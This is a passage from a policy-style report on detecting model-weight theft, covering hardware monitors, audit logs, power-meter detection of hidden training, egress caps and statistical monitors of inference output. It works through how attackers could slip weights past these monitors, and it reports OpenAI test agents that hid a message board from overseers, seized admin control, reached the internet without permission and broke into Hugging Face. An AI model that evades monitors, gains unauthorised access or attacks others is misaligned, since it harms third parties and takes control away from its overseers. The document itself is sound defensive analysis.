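If an intruder on the host can switch off a monitor, the monitor should run somewhere else. One option is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of accelerators, proposes a DPU in every server of an AI data center to control access to data, enforce network rules and detect attacks. Its DOCA Argus software runs on the card, so it would keep running if an intruder disabled the monitoring software on the host. Argus inspects the host's memory, but according to NVIDIA's documentation it reads only the data structures of the host operating system's core.

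When NVIDIA announced Argus in April 2025, it claimed that the software adds no overhead (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Buyers should test that claim on their own workloads. Because Argus reads the operating system's structures, it would probably also miss a transfer that an accelerator starts by itself.

Whether the card records a host's traffic depends on its settings. *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering physics data, describes two modes. In one, the card handles all traffic to and from the host. In the other, it acts as a separate server, and traffic can reach the host without passing through it. A developer using the second mode could truthfully tell an inspector that every server has a security card, yet have no record from those cards of what the hosts send. The card in the SkimROOT prototype also supports remote logins from the host. Administrators should block these logins, or an intruder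 with a stolen password could move from the host to the card.

Research on network cards that recognize intrusions on their own is less advanced. *FSNIC* (2026) presents a compact detector for a programmable network card, but the detector had not yet been deployed on a board or evaluated on live traffic.

Network switches offer a simpler record that developers can use today. A switch counts the data passing through each port, and an intruder on a host cannot change that count without breaking into the switch too. To prevent theft, Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on a hardware limit on outgoing data, but they would also compare traffic with its expected volume and type. They want each accelerator to prove which firmware it is running, with a signature that another machine can check without trusting the host. Current products fall short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for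 example, code verification still depends on a protected part of the host's processor.

### The advantage of repetitive work

Training is repetitive, which helps defenders a great deal. About once a second, for weeks, each machine does a burst of computation and then exchanges a similar amount of data with the same other machines. An office network has no such pattern because hundreds of people do different things on it every day. Jain and colleagues also note that training clusters tend to be more uniform and more tightly controlled than the machines that serve finished models.

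Early in a run, security staff can record a baseline of which machines exchange data, how much each one sends per step, which programs run, when checkpoints appear and which accounts read them. If a run reads a checkpoint back only after a hardware fault, a read without a fault deserves investigation, even if the account has permission and the login looks normal. On an office network, a similar read of a large file would attract no attention.

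An intruder can adapt by copying slowly or by waiting for a real fault, when reads are normal. If the intruder was already there when the baseline was recorded, the baseline will include the intruder's activity. Comparing machines with each other requires no history. *SysOM-AI* finds slow machines this way, but the method assumes that only a few machines are abnormal, and it works less well when most of them degrade together. Someone who alters the software image that every machine loads would change them all alike, so comparing them might show nothing.

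Baselines work worst on shared research clusters. Researchers start short jobs, change their code several times a day, and load each other's checkpoints to fine-tune or examine them. New programs and unexpected reads are routine there, so a detector sensitive enough to catch a theft also raises constant false alarms. The weights on these clusters may be just as valuable as those on the main training cluster.

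Thiergart and colleagues would separate the two kinds of work. Systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would run only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding, while researchers would run experiments elsewhere. Activity on the restricted systems would then be predictable enough for a baseline, but researchers could no longer try a new idea on the real weights the same afternoon. A more modest license condition could require baselines on clusters that carry out large runs and, on research clusters, a complete record of who opened which weights.

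### Following one checkpoint

Suppose that a training run writes a two-terabyte checkpoint at two in the morning and an engineer wants to test it that day. The copy travels to an evaluation server at ten gigabits per second. The following records would let an investigator reconstruct the whole journey:

| Time | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The run writes the checkpoint to the store | Job number, program hash, writing machines, file sizes and hashes |
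| 2:10 | The register of weights gains an entry | Location of the copy and accounts that may open it |
| 9:15 | The engineer asks for a copy | Login, device, reason, destination |
| 9:40 | A second person approves | Approver, permitted files, time at which the approval expires |
| 9:45 | The store releases the files | Account, receiving machine, amount read, any access key issued |
| 9:45 to 10:12 | The data crosses the network | Switch counts near the store and near the evaluation server |
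| 10:15 | The evaluation server saves the copy | Hash of the files that arrived; new entry in the register |
| 10:30 | The server loads the weights and runs tests | Job number, program hash, accelerators used |
| 18:00 | The server deletes the copy | Deletion entry and the result of a check that the files are gone |

These records are most useful together. If the store released the checkpoint twice but the register lists only one new copy, the other copy needs explaining. If the switch near the store counted four terabytes and the one near the evaluation server counted two, some of the data went elsewhere. Approval by a second person follows the draft SL5 standard, under which the system itself would enforce the rule and at least one of the two people would belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

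Engineers often convert weights to a more compact number format before testing, which changes the file's size and hash. The conversion needs its own entry linking the new file to the old one, or the register will contain a file of unknown origin. RDMA can also leave a gap in the register, because a store may record that it issued a key but not the reads that followed. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests enforcing short-lived, narrowly scoped keys close to the network card. If each key opens one checkpoint for half an hour, the record of issued keys is almost a record of which checkpoints were copied and when.

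Developers can't manage any of this if copies of the weights are scattered across dozens of systems. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems starting at SL2, and describes this as a prerequisite for many other controls.

### Keeping logs out of an intruder's reach

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can usually edit or delete the logs stored there. Each machine should therefore send its records to a separate collector immediately. When SysOM-AI's central service is unavailable, its agents keep data on the machine for up to an hour. That is sensible for diagnosing slow training, but in a security log it would give an intruder who cut the connection time to alter the records. Security staff should be alerted when a machine stops sending logs.

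The log collector needs its own administrators and accounts. If the people who run the cluster can also delete its logs, an intruder with one stolen password can take the weights and hide the theft. Write-once storage adds protection because records in it cannot be changed or deleted before a set date. At SL4, RAND calls for protecting the monitoring logs in hardware and automatically detecting anomalies in them. Developers should also restrict who can read the logs, since an intruder could use them to learn which machines hold weights and which staff can access those weights.

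All machines should take their time from a common source, and the collector should add its own time of arrival to each record. In the example above, the approval comes five minutes before the release. If the store's clock were ten minutes slow, its log would put the release before the approval, and a legitimate copy would look like theft. An error in the other direction could make a theft look approved. Baydamirli and Unat synchronize clocks with the Precision Time Protocol, a standard method for networks, to put events from different machines on one timeline in nanoseconds. Agreement to within a second is enough for tracking the movement of checkpoints.

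Some advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years, and a developer that deletes its logs after ninety days would by then have lost the record of how the intruder got in. Keeping detailed network records from thousands of machines for years would be expensive because they are so large, but the most important records are small. A four-month run that saves hourly produces about 2,900 checkpoints. Even if a thousand machines each wrote part of every checkpoint and logged an entry, the log would have fewer than three million entries and fit on a laptop. A license could reasonably require developers to keep records of logins, approvals, weight access and firmware changes for several years, and detailed traffic records for a few weeks.

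### A signal from the power supply

All of these records come from equipment that the developer runs, but Kimpson and colleagues propose a signal from a meter that an outside inspector installs on the data center's power supply.

Accelerators draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. In a training run they all switch between the two together, about once a second, so the whole site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular cycle. When the site runs a finished model for users, the mix of requests changes constantly and there is normally no regular cycle. The frequency of the training cycle drifts because heat and faulty parts change the length of a training step. The detector therefore splits the power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the strongest path from frame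 to frame, penalizing every jump in frequency to avoid linking unrelated noise.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated readings from a data center where one large job accounted for 90 percent of the peak power and small training and fine-tuning jobs accounted for the rest. The large job either trained a model or served one to users, and the detector had five minutes of readings to tell which. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 percent of the serving cases, it recognized at least 96 percent of the training runs at every level of beat drift they tested. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98 percent to 59 percent when the beat drifted even slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

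They also tried eight ways to hide training. Seven of them hid at most about a quarter of the five-minute windows, and hiding a quarter made training take more than twice as long. The eighth, varying the amount of work in each step, hid 55 percent of the windows, or 73 percent in another version, without slowing the machines. But the model learned less from the same computation, and in trials with a very small model the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. With a full day of readings, the detector still caught 87 percent of the best-hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run.

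Nobody has yet confirmed these rates at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues modeled the power used in serving but did not check their model against measurements. Batteries between the meter and the accelerators could smooth out the regular swings in power, and an operator might install them anyway to reduce strain on the grid. Other repetitive work, such as evaluating a model in bulk, could set off a false alarm.

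The study concerns an operator who hides training from an inspector, so the meter would help against intruders only in some cases. It would not reveal the copying of a checkpoint, which doesn't produce the repeating pattern that training does. On a cluster that trains around the clock, that pattern is always present, and an intruder's small fine-tuning job would blend into the background jobs that the threshold already allows for. The meter would be most useful for checking the logs. If it indicated hours of large-scale training but the scheduler's log contained no large job, then an intruder was using the accelerators, somebody had altered the log, or other repetitive work had set off the detector.

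## Detecting model weights on their way out

An intruder who opens a checkpoint unnoticed still has to get a copy out of the developer's network. Weight files are so large that this takes time, and the developer can influence how long by limiting uploads. Greenblatt (2024) pointed out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that weights differ in size from most other secrets. Source code or a dissident's emails fit in a small file, and an upload limit low enough to hold them back would also stop ordinary work.

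### How long a copy takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second that nobody notices

Copying one terabyte takes about nine days at 10 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second. Brown and Mazeika explain in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that thieves can compress weights before sending them. A limit must therefore be based on a smaller file than the one in the developer's storage.

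The rate in the formula is the total across every route out of the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at the same time. A limit on each server would do little against this without a limit on the total.

Rinberg and colleagues also argue that stealing a model over months or years may not be worthwhile, because the model will be out of date by the time the copy is complete. That is probably true for a commercial rival. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models exist, so three months may be too short for such a model.

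### Limiting what can leave

Suppose a training cluster holds a one-terabyte model and normally sends out 2 megabits per second of logs, measurements and test results. The developer first closes nearly all the routes out of the cluster, leaving perhaps two gateways. This step matters most because one forgotten connection, such as a vendor's maintenance line, invalidates the rest of the calculation.

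The developer then caps the gateways' combined traffic at 10 megabits per second. The cap works even when nobody is monitoring the traffic. If the gateway hardware enforces it, an intruder who controls the servers can't raise it.

The cap has to leave room for legitimate traffic, which comes in bursts. Some legitimate transfers are too large for it. Under the cap, the developer would need nine days to send the finished model to the data center that will serve it, the same time a thief would need to steal it. The developer can raise the cap for a few hours, for one named destination, after two people have approved the transfer. Thieves will look for exceptions like this, so each one should leave a record and expire automatically.

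The alarm threshold should be well below the cap. If the alarm sounds when average traffic over the past 24 hours exceeds 3 megabits per second, a thief can use only about 1 megabit per second without setting it off, and copying the model at that rate takes three months. A thief who ignores the alarm can use the 8 megabits per second that legitimate traffic leaves free, but this sets off the alarm after about three hours. If an analyst takes another nine hours to respond, the thief will have copied about 43 gigabytes, or 4 percent of the model.

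Automatic blocking removes most of that delay. On a training cluster it causes little disruption, because training continues while the gateway holds the logs. On servers that handle customer requests, a false alarm would interrupt the service, so managers will want a person to decide. Whoever reviews the alarm can compare the transfer with the approvals and the register of copies. If no approval matches, the block stays in place while the security team traces the machine that sent the data.

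A license condition could express all of this as a minimum time, such as 60 days, for copying the compressed weights unnoticed. The developer could choose its own equipment, and an inspector could calculate the copying time from traffic records and alarm settings. A limit in megabits per second, by contrast, would need revising whenever models grew.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold the company's model weights. The company considered this control more unusual and experimental than its other new security measures. To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and how, and Anthropic says this work improved its detection and response. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests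 theft.

Anthropic expected to lower its bandwidth limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to copy the weights without being noticed first, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. This implies the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, and described the bandwidth limits as a step toward that. It also said it still had work to do on reducing exceptions to its security controls and ways of bypassing them.

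The document gives no bandwidth figure, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take. Secrecy is reasonable, because thieves could learn from a published threshold how fast they could copy without triggering the alarm. A regulator could receive the figure in confidence. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page says a compliance framework from December 2025 also covers how the company protects its weights. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is harder, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* found less public detail about OpenAI.

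### Servers that have to send data out

Bandwidth limits are much less effective on inference servers, which send text to customers all day. Rinberg and colleagues say normal traffic at such data centers is often hundreds of gigabytes per day. A service that sends out one terabyte a day averages about 93 megabits per second. Any cap that allows this also lets a thief who controls the servers send out a one-terabyte model in a day by replacing or altering the responses.

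Greenblatt's proposal for these servers limits the total amount of data they send out, not just the speed. At the extreme, the limit would be smaller than the weights, so even an attacker who controlled every server couldn't get a full copy out. This works only if total normal traffic is no larger than roughly the size of the weights. According to a reply in the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the two are reasonably likely to be of comparable scale for a developer's most capable model. But a service that sends out a terabyte a day would use up a one-terabyte allowance on its first day, so its developer would have to check what the traffic contains.

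Simple filters catch crude attempts. One kind searches responses for suspicious patterns, such as long strings of numbers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes another, which uses a language model to measure how surprising each response is and flags the most surprising ones. Both take little compute, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past them with text that looks ordinary. A stronger test checks whether the model would have produced exactly that text.

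### Recomputing a response

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server draws one at random using a formula that starts from a number called the seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the draw should always give the same token. An attacker who alters a response has to replace some of these tokens with others.

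Rinberg and colleagues propose a check based on this. The server that passes messages to customers logs every prompt, response and seed, along with the version of the model and its code. A separate, trusted machine takes a random sample of these records, recalculates the probabilities, repeats each draw and compares the resulting token with the one the customer received.

The trusted machine reads the prompt and the complete response in a single pass, which gives it the probabilities at every position without generating the response again. In short conversations, this uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the response. A mismatch at one position also doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the machine evaluates each position using the text that actually came before it.

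The developer can check a sample of responses instead of all of them. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of the responses, 460 random picks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered response, and 12,460 picks have the same chance of including at least 100. The attacker must not be able to predict the picks, because they could then alter only responses that won't be checked.

### Why honest servers produce mismatches

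Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Inference servers change the order of their additions depending on how many customers' requests they process together, so two runs can give slightly different probabilities even when nobody has tampered with them. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the draw selects.

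Rinberg and colleagues measured the effect by sending one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. They combined the responses into a tree that branched wherever two diverged. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had a single continuation, and about 5 percent had two. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 percent had a single continuation, so a busy commercial service is much noisier than a laboratory test.

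An alarm for every mismatch would therefore be useless, so the checker scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it, given the seed and a small amount of numerical noise. To set the threshold, the developer scores tokens from a server it trusts. A threshold at the lowest 1 percent of those scores will flag about 1 percent of honest tokens. A more lenient threshold flags fewer honest tokens but lets an attacker choose from more tokens without being flagged.

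The score also flags some honest tokens. On one model, about 0.1 percent of them received the most suspicious score possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model ranked the token before the random draw. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it was among the model's top choices (the top eight, in their main results) and "dangerous" if it was not.

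### How much could still get through

To calculate what an attacker could achieve despite the checker, Rinberg and colleagues define a game. The attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which represents the weights, and tries to convey it through a response. If the checker flags the response, the attacker loses. If the response passes and the accomplice recovers every bit, the attacker wins. The definition of security has two parts:

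- The checker flags an honest response with probability at most α.
- The attacker's chance of winning exceeds that of a blind guess, which is 1 in 2ⁿ, by at most ε.

The limits come from counting the tokens that would pass the checker at each position. If *A* tokens would pass, the attacker's choice conveys at most log₂ *A* bits, which is one bit for two tokens and nothing for one. With no checker, the attacker could choose from the whole vocabulary and convey about 16 bits per token.

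The most general of the three bounds assumes that both the attacker and the accomplice know the seed. For a response of ℓ tokens and a threshold that allows τ bits per token:

ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ

The attacker has almost no chance of getting the weights out until ℓτ, the number of tokens sent times the bits per token that the threshold allows, is close to *n*, the model's size in bits. For example, if the threshold allows 0.1 bits per token, the attacker would need about 80 trillion tokens to send out a one-terabyte model.

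The other bounds assume that the accomplice doesn't know the seed. In the experiments, about 2 percent of positions allowed more than one token, and Rinberg and colleagues simplify by assuming that each of these positions allows exactly two. If the attacker also has little time to search for favorable responses, the limit is slightly above 0.02 bits per token, so sending out a terabyte takes almost 400 trillion tokens. The remaining bound assumes that a trusted system releases the randomness one token at a time, which should make it the strictest. But the printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same inputs, so it probably contains a mistake. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that an attacker might find prompts with more free positions than the ones they tested.

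The experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations and four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who passed the checks could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity. With roughly a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is a worst case for the defender, since it assumes the attacker makes perfect use of every token that would pass. Compression would shorten the theft.

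The false-alarm rate is less clear because the paper gives it as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² percent in another. On average, the higher rate would produce five false flags in every 500-token response, and the lower rate would produce one in every twenty such responses. The security team's workload would depend largely on which rate is correct.

The results also depend on several conditions that a developer would have to maintain:

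- Every response that leaves the data center matches a recorded request, and nobody can alter the records.
- The attacker can't choose or influence the seeds.
- No other channel is open, such as the timing of the responses.
- The attacker hasn't broken into the trusted machine.

The trusted machine needs a copy of the weights, so it is also a target. However, it only has to report whether a response passed, so the developer can limit its outgoing traffic far more tightly than an inference server's. An inspector could check most of these conditions without understanding the statistics, for example by asking who administers the trusted machine and whether the same people run the inference servers.

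Checking responses requires developers to keep customers' conversations, at least temporarily. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym and looking more closely only when the count is high. The same system finds software faults, because a broken server also produces text that the model would not have generated. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to run it.

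### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of many tokens into a decision. A busy service regularly flags some legitimately generated tokens, so a single flag can't justify an investigation. A patient attacker may also never produce a response that looks suspicious by itself. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses this with an e-process.

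An e-process is a running score of the evidence that something has changed, built so that the score isn't expected to rise as long as the server is honest. It works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets before each response that it will look suspicious, at odds that are fair or slightly unfavorable if the server is honest. If the money grows to 200, either the gambler has been extremely lucky or the server has changed. After each response, the score changes as follows:

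new score = old score × [1 + λ(*A* − *q*)]

Here *A* is 1 if the response looked suspicious and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses look suspicious, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets λ using only earlier responses. Suppose that *q* is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. A suspicious response then triples the score and any other response halves it. On an honest server, where one response in five looks suspicious, the expected change in the score is zero. If an attack makes 60 percent of responses look suspicious, the score passes 200 after about 14 responses on average.

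A result known as Ville's inequality gives the guarantee. On an honest server, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring continues. The cautious estimates may themselves be too low, with a probability of at most γ. Together:

probability of any false alarm, ever ≤ α + γ

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set both α and γ to 0.005, so the alarm sounds at a score of 200 and the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent. An ordinary test with a 1 percent error rate would eventually raise a false alarm if repeated after every response.

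On the four models tested, between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of exfiltration. But harmless mismatches occur mostly where two tokens were almost tied. In the closest ties, 10 to 40 percent of honest tokens mismatched, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent where the gap between them was widest. The monitor therefore counts a response as suspicious only if it contains a mismatch at a wide gap. It uses seven definitions of "wide", keeps a score for each and averages the seven scores.

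The guarantee requires honest behavior during calibration to match honest behavior later. The server must therefore be honest during calibration, and calibration and monitoring must use the same kinds of prompts, model, hardware and software. A commercial service will often break this assumption because customers change what they ask and engineers update the software, and the developer then has to recalibrate. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not whether the monitor will detect an attack.

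### Results on four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested one attacker that didn't know the seed and another that knew it and could make its alterations resemble harmless mismatches. They tested the second attacker at average rates of roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token. In each test the monitor read up to 250 responses.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Attacker without the seed: median responses before alarm | Attacker with the seed: share detected at low, middle and high rate |
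|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |

The monitor detected the attacker without the seed in every test and never raised a false alarm. Against the attacker with the seed, it succeeded at the higher rates on the two models with few harmless mismatches and failed almost completely on the other two. The latter two are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences may change which parameters a model uses, but say that four models are too few to establish this.

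For comparison, they applied the classification from Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule never caught the attacker who lacked the seed, and it raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of the honest tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed an alarm based on a single token, but it shows that a good score for each token is not enough for a usable alarm.

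The perfect figures are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would provide, because the 1,000 simulated sequences behind each percentage all draw on the same 250 responses. The servers also handled one request at a time. Commercial servers process many together, which is the most common source of numerical noise, and more noise would make an attacker harder to detect. The monitor may therefore perform worse on a real service than it did on the two easier models.

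The attacks that escaped detection were slow. Suppose a service sends out one terabyte of text a day, at about four bytes per token. An attacker who controlled all of that text and conveyed 0.03 bits per token would need nearly three years, rather than one day, to copy an uncompressed one-terabyte model. The added time comes from forcing the attacker to go slowly, not from catching the attacker.

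Developers can also make the attacker's task harder. Keeping the seeds on a separate system would leave the better-informed attacker without them, in the same position as the attacker that the monitor caught every time. The tested attacks also needed the service to return token probabilities along with the text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report, based on the companies' documentation, that Anthropic's interface has no field for these probabilities, that OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3 models. Withholding the probabilities blocks the tested attacks but not every possible variant.

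Egress limits are readier to become a license requirement than response verification, because the arithmetic is simple and a developer already uses them. Response verification still needs a trial on a large commercial service before a regulator could set an error rate. Until then, a license could require developers to keep the records that verification needs, including the seeds.

### Thefts these checks miss

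Network limits don't stop a person from carrying a terabyte out of a building in a pocket, so the developer also has to keep an inventory of storage drives and compare it with what is in the racks. The inventory should include failed drives, since they may still hold readable weights when a technician removes them. If the drives are encrypted, a thief can't read the weights without also getting the key.

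Finished models often stay for long periods in the memory of accelerators rented from a cloud company. Jain and colleagues describe an attack in which a neighboring machine copies that memory, which can bypass the exits that the developer monitors. Any limit on egress would therefore have to bind the cloud company too.

The calculation also fails if an attacker steals a decryption key. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup from a backup service, where security may be looser, and then needs only the key from the developer's main systems. A typical key is 256 bits long and passes through a limit of 1 megabit per second in about a quarter of a millisecond. Verifying responses doesn't solve this problem either, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets could leak at rates their monitor misses. The developer can keep keys in hardware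 that decrypts files without releasing the key, and can record each time a backup is restored. Backups also need their own egress limits, even though they are encrypted.

A rival can also use distillation to copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. The rival sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. These answers are exactly what the model should have produced, so they pass every verification test, and they leave as normal customer traffic. Rinberg and colleagues recommend limiting how much each customer can ask and checking the identity of the heaviest users. A customer with a valid account may not have gained unauthorized access, so a license condition about access attempts would not cover distillation unless the legislator added it explicitly.

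## Detecting misuse of legitimate access by staff, contractors and AI agents

Controls against outsiders check for failed logins, unfamiliar devices, known malicious programs and connections from unexpected places. An engineer who opens a checkpoint to steal it, using her own account and laptop, produces none of these signs. Neither does an AI agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools by itself, when it works under an account that the developer gave it. To detect this kind of misuse, a developer has to know what each account is for and compare that with how it is used.

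In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to open a file does not violate the main federal hacking statute by opening it for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors can still charge that person with stealing trade secrets. But a license condition that covered only "unauthorized access" in the statute's sense might not cover a researcher who was allowed to open model weights and copied them to sell. The condition should therefore define authorization by the purpose of the access as well as by the account used.

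### Five methods and their false triggers

The simplest method is to tie each access to a stated purpose. The checkpoint store requires a task number before it releases a file, and software checks that the task is open, that it needs this checkpoint and that the copy is going to the right place. A colleague can catch a thief who invents a task by checking whether the work exists.

Requiring a second person's approval forces a thief to deceive or recruit that person. This safeguard weakens when approvers get thirty requests a day and stop reading them, so the software should look for careless approvals too.

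Security staff can also compare each user's activity with that user's own past and with their peers' activity. Suppose an engineer who normally opens about four checkpoints a week opens forty. That is unusual for her, but if her whole team did the same, a deadline probably explains it. As with machines, comparison with peers also works on someone who has misbehaved since the first day. Both comparisons will probably miss a thief who takes only one extra checkpoint a week.

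A decoy is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A false checkpoint can have a plausible name and the usual size but contain random numbers, and a false key can grant no access but trigger an alert when someone uses it. Opening the file or using the key even once is enough to justify an investigation. Backup programs read every file, though, so staff usually exempt them from the alerts, and an intruder who controls the backup account can then read both decoys and real weights without triggering one. Decoys also fail to detect an employee who already knows where the real checkpoint is.

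When someone leaves, the developer closes their accounts, replaces any shared keys and reviews what they copied. How much the review finds depends on how far back it goes.

| Method | What raises an alert | Innocent behavior that also raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A read with no open task; a copy sent somewhere the task doesn't need it | An urgent repair at night; a researcher following a hunch |
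| Second approval | A read without approval; two people who always approve each other within seconds | An emergency; a small team with only two qualified people |
| Own past and peers | Many more reads than usual, at new hours or to new destinations | A new project, a deadline, a move to another team |
| Decoys | Any read of a false checkpoint or use of a false key | Search indexing, a security scan, curiosity |
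| Departure checks | Large uploads before a resignation; activity after the last day | Saving family photos; handing work to a colleague; a forgotten automated job |

### An engineer at Google and a contractor for Anthropic

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had stolen thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An egress limit would hardly have slowed him, because documents are much smaller than model weights.

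According to the federal indictment, Ding uploaded files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He first pasted their contents into new documents, so a filter that recognized Google's confidential files could have missed the copies. In December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. Google noticed and questioned him. He said he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He resigned on December 26. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. The company then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the year of earlier uploads.

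Google thus found the first upload about nineteen months after it happened, in records it already had. If Google had searched Ding's full history when it first questioned him, it would have found the upload about three weeks sooner. A departure check covering only the last ninety days would have missed the main theft, which had ended almost eight months before he resigned. Building records could also have alerted Google, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China. A login from one country and a badge scan in another on the same day should start an inquiry, although remote-access software often makes a login appear to come from the wrong country.

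The second case involved use of a model, with no reported copying of its weights. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to a Bloomberg report summarized by SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group in a private online forum got access the same day and kept using the model. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials.

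Bloomberg broke the story two weeks after the access began. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the vendor had noticed anything before the journalists did. Checking use of the model each day against a list of each contractor's assigned tests could have revealed the problem, because the forum members were not doing the contractor's work. They reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks, so a monitor that flagged only dangerous requests might have missed them.

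A license condition that covered only the developer's own staff and buildings would not apply to this case. The developer could instead give contractors access only through accounts that it monitors itself, with one account per person.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

In the next two cases, the users were AI agents that OpenAI was running in internal tests. The first ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes an isolated test environment in which agents could install software from an internal package store. By design, many of them used the same credential for it. In May 2026 some agents began leaving notes for one another in the store, which became an improvised message board. The company had three chances to act before the break-in:

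- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and learned of the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new jobs. The leaders in charge of incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

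Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The evaluation organization METR studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

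Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts combined exposed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on July 16, when the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity on its own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 they connected the two incidents. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which relays a Reuters report.

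OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that reads agents' reasoning as they work. It claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for. The June 27 alert reached staff in time, and they let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on warnings as well as a failure to see them.

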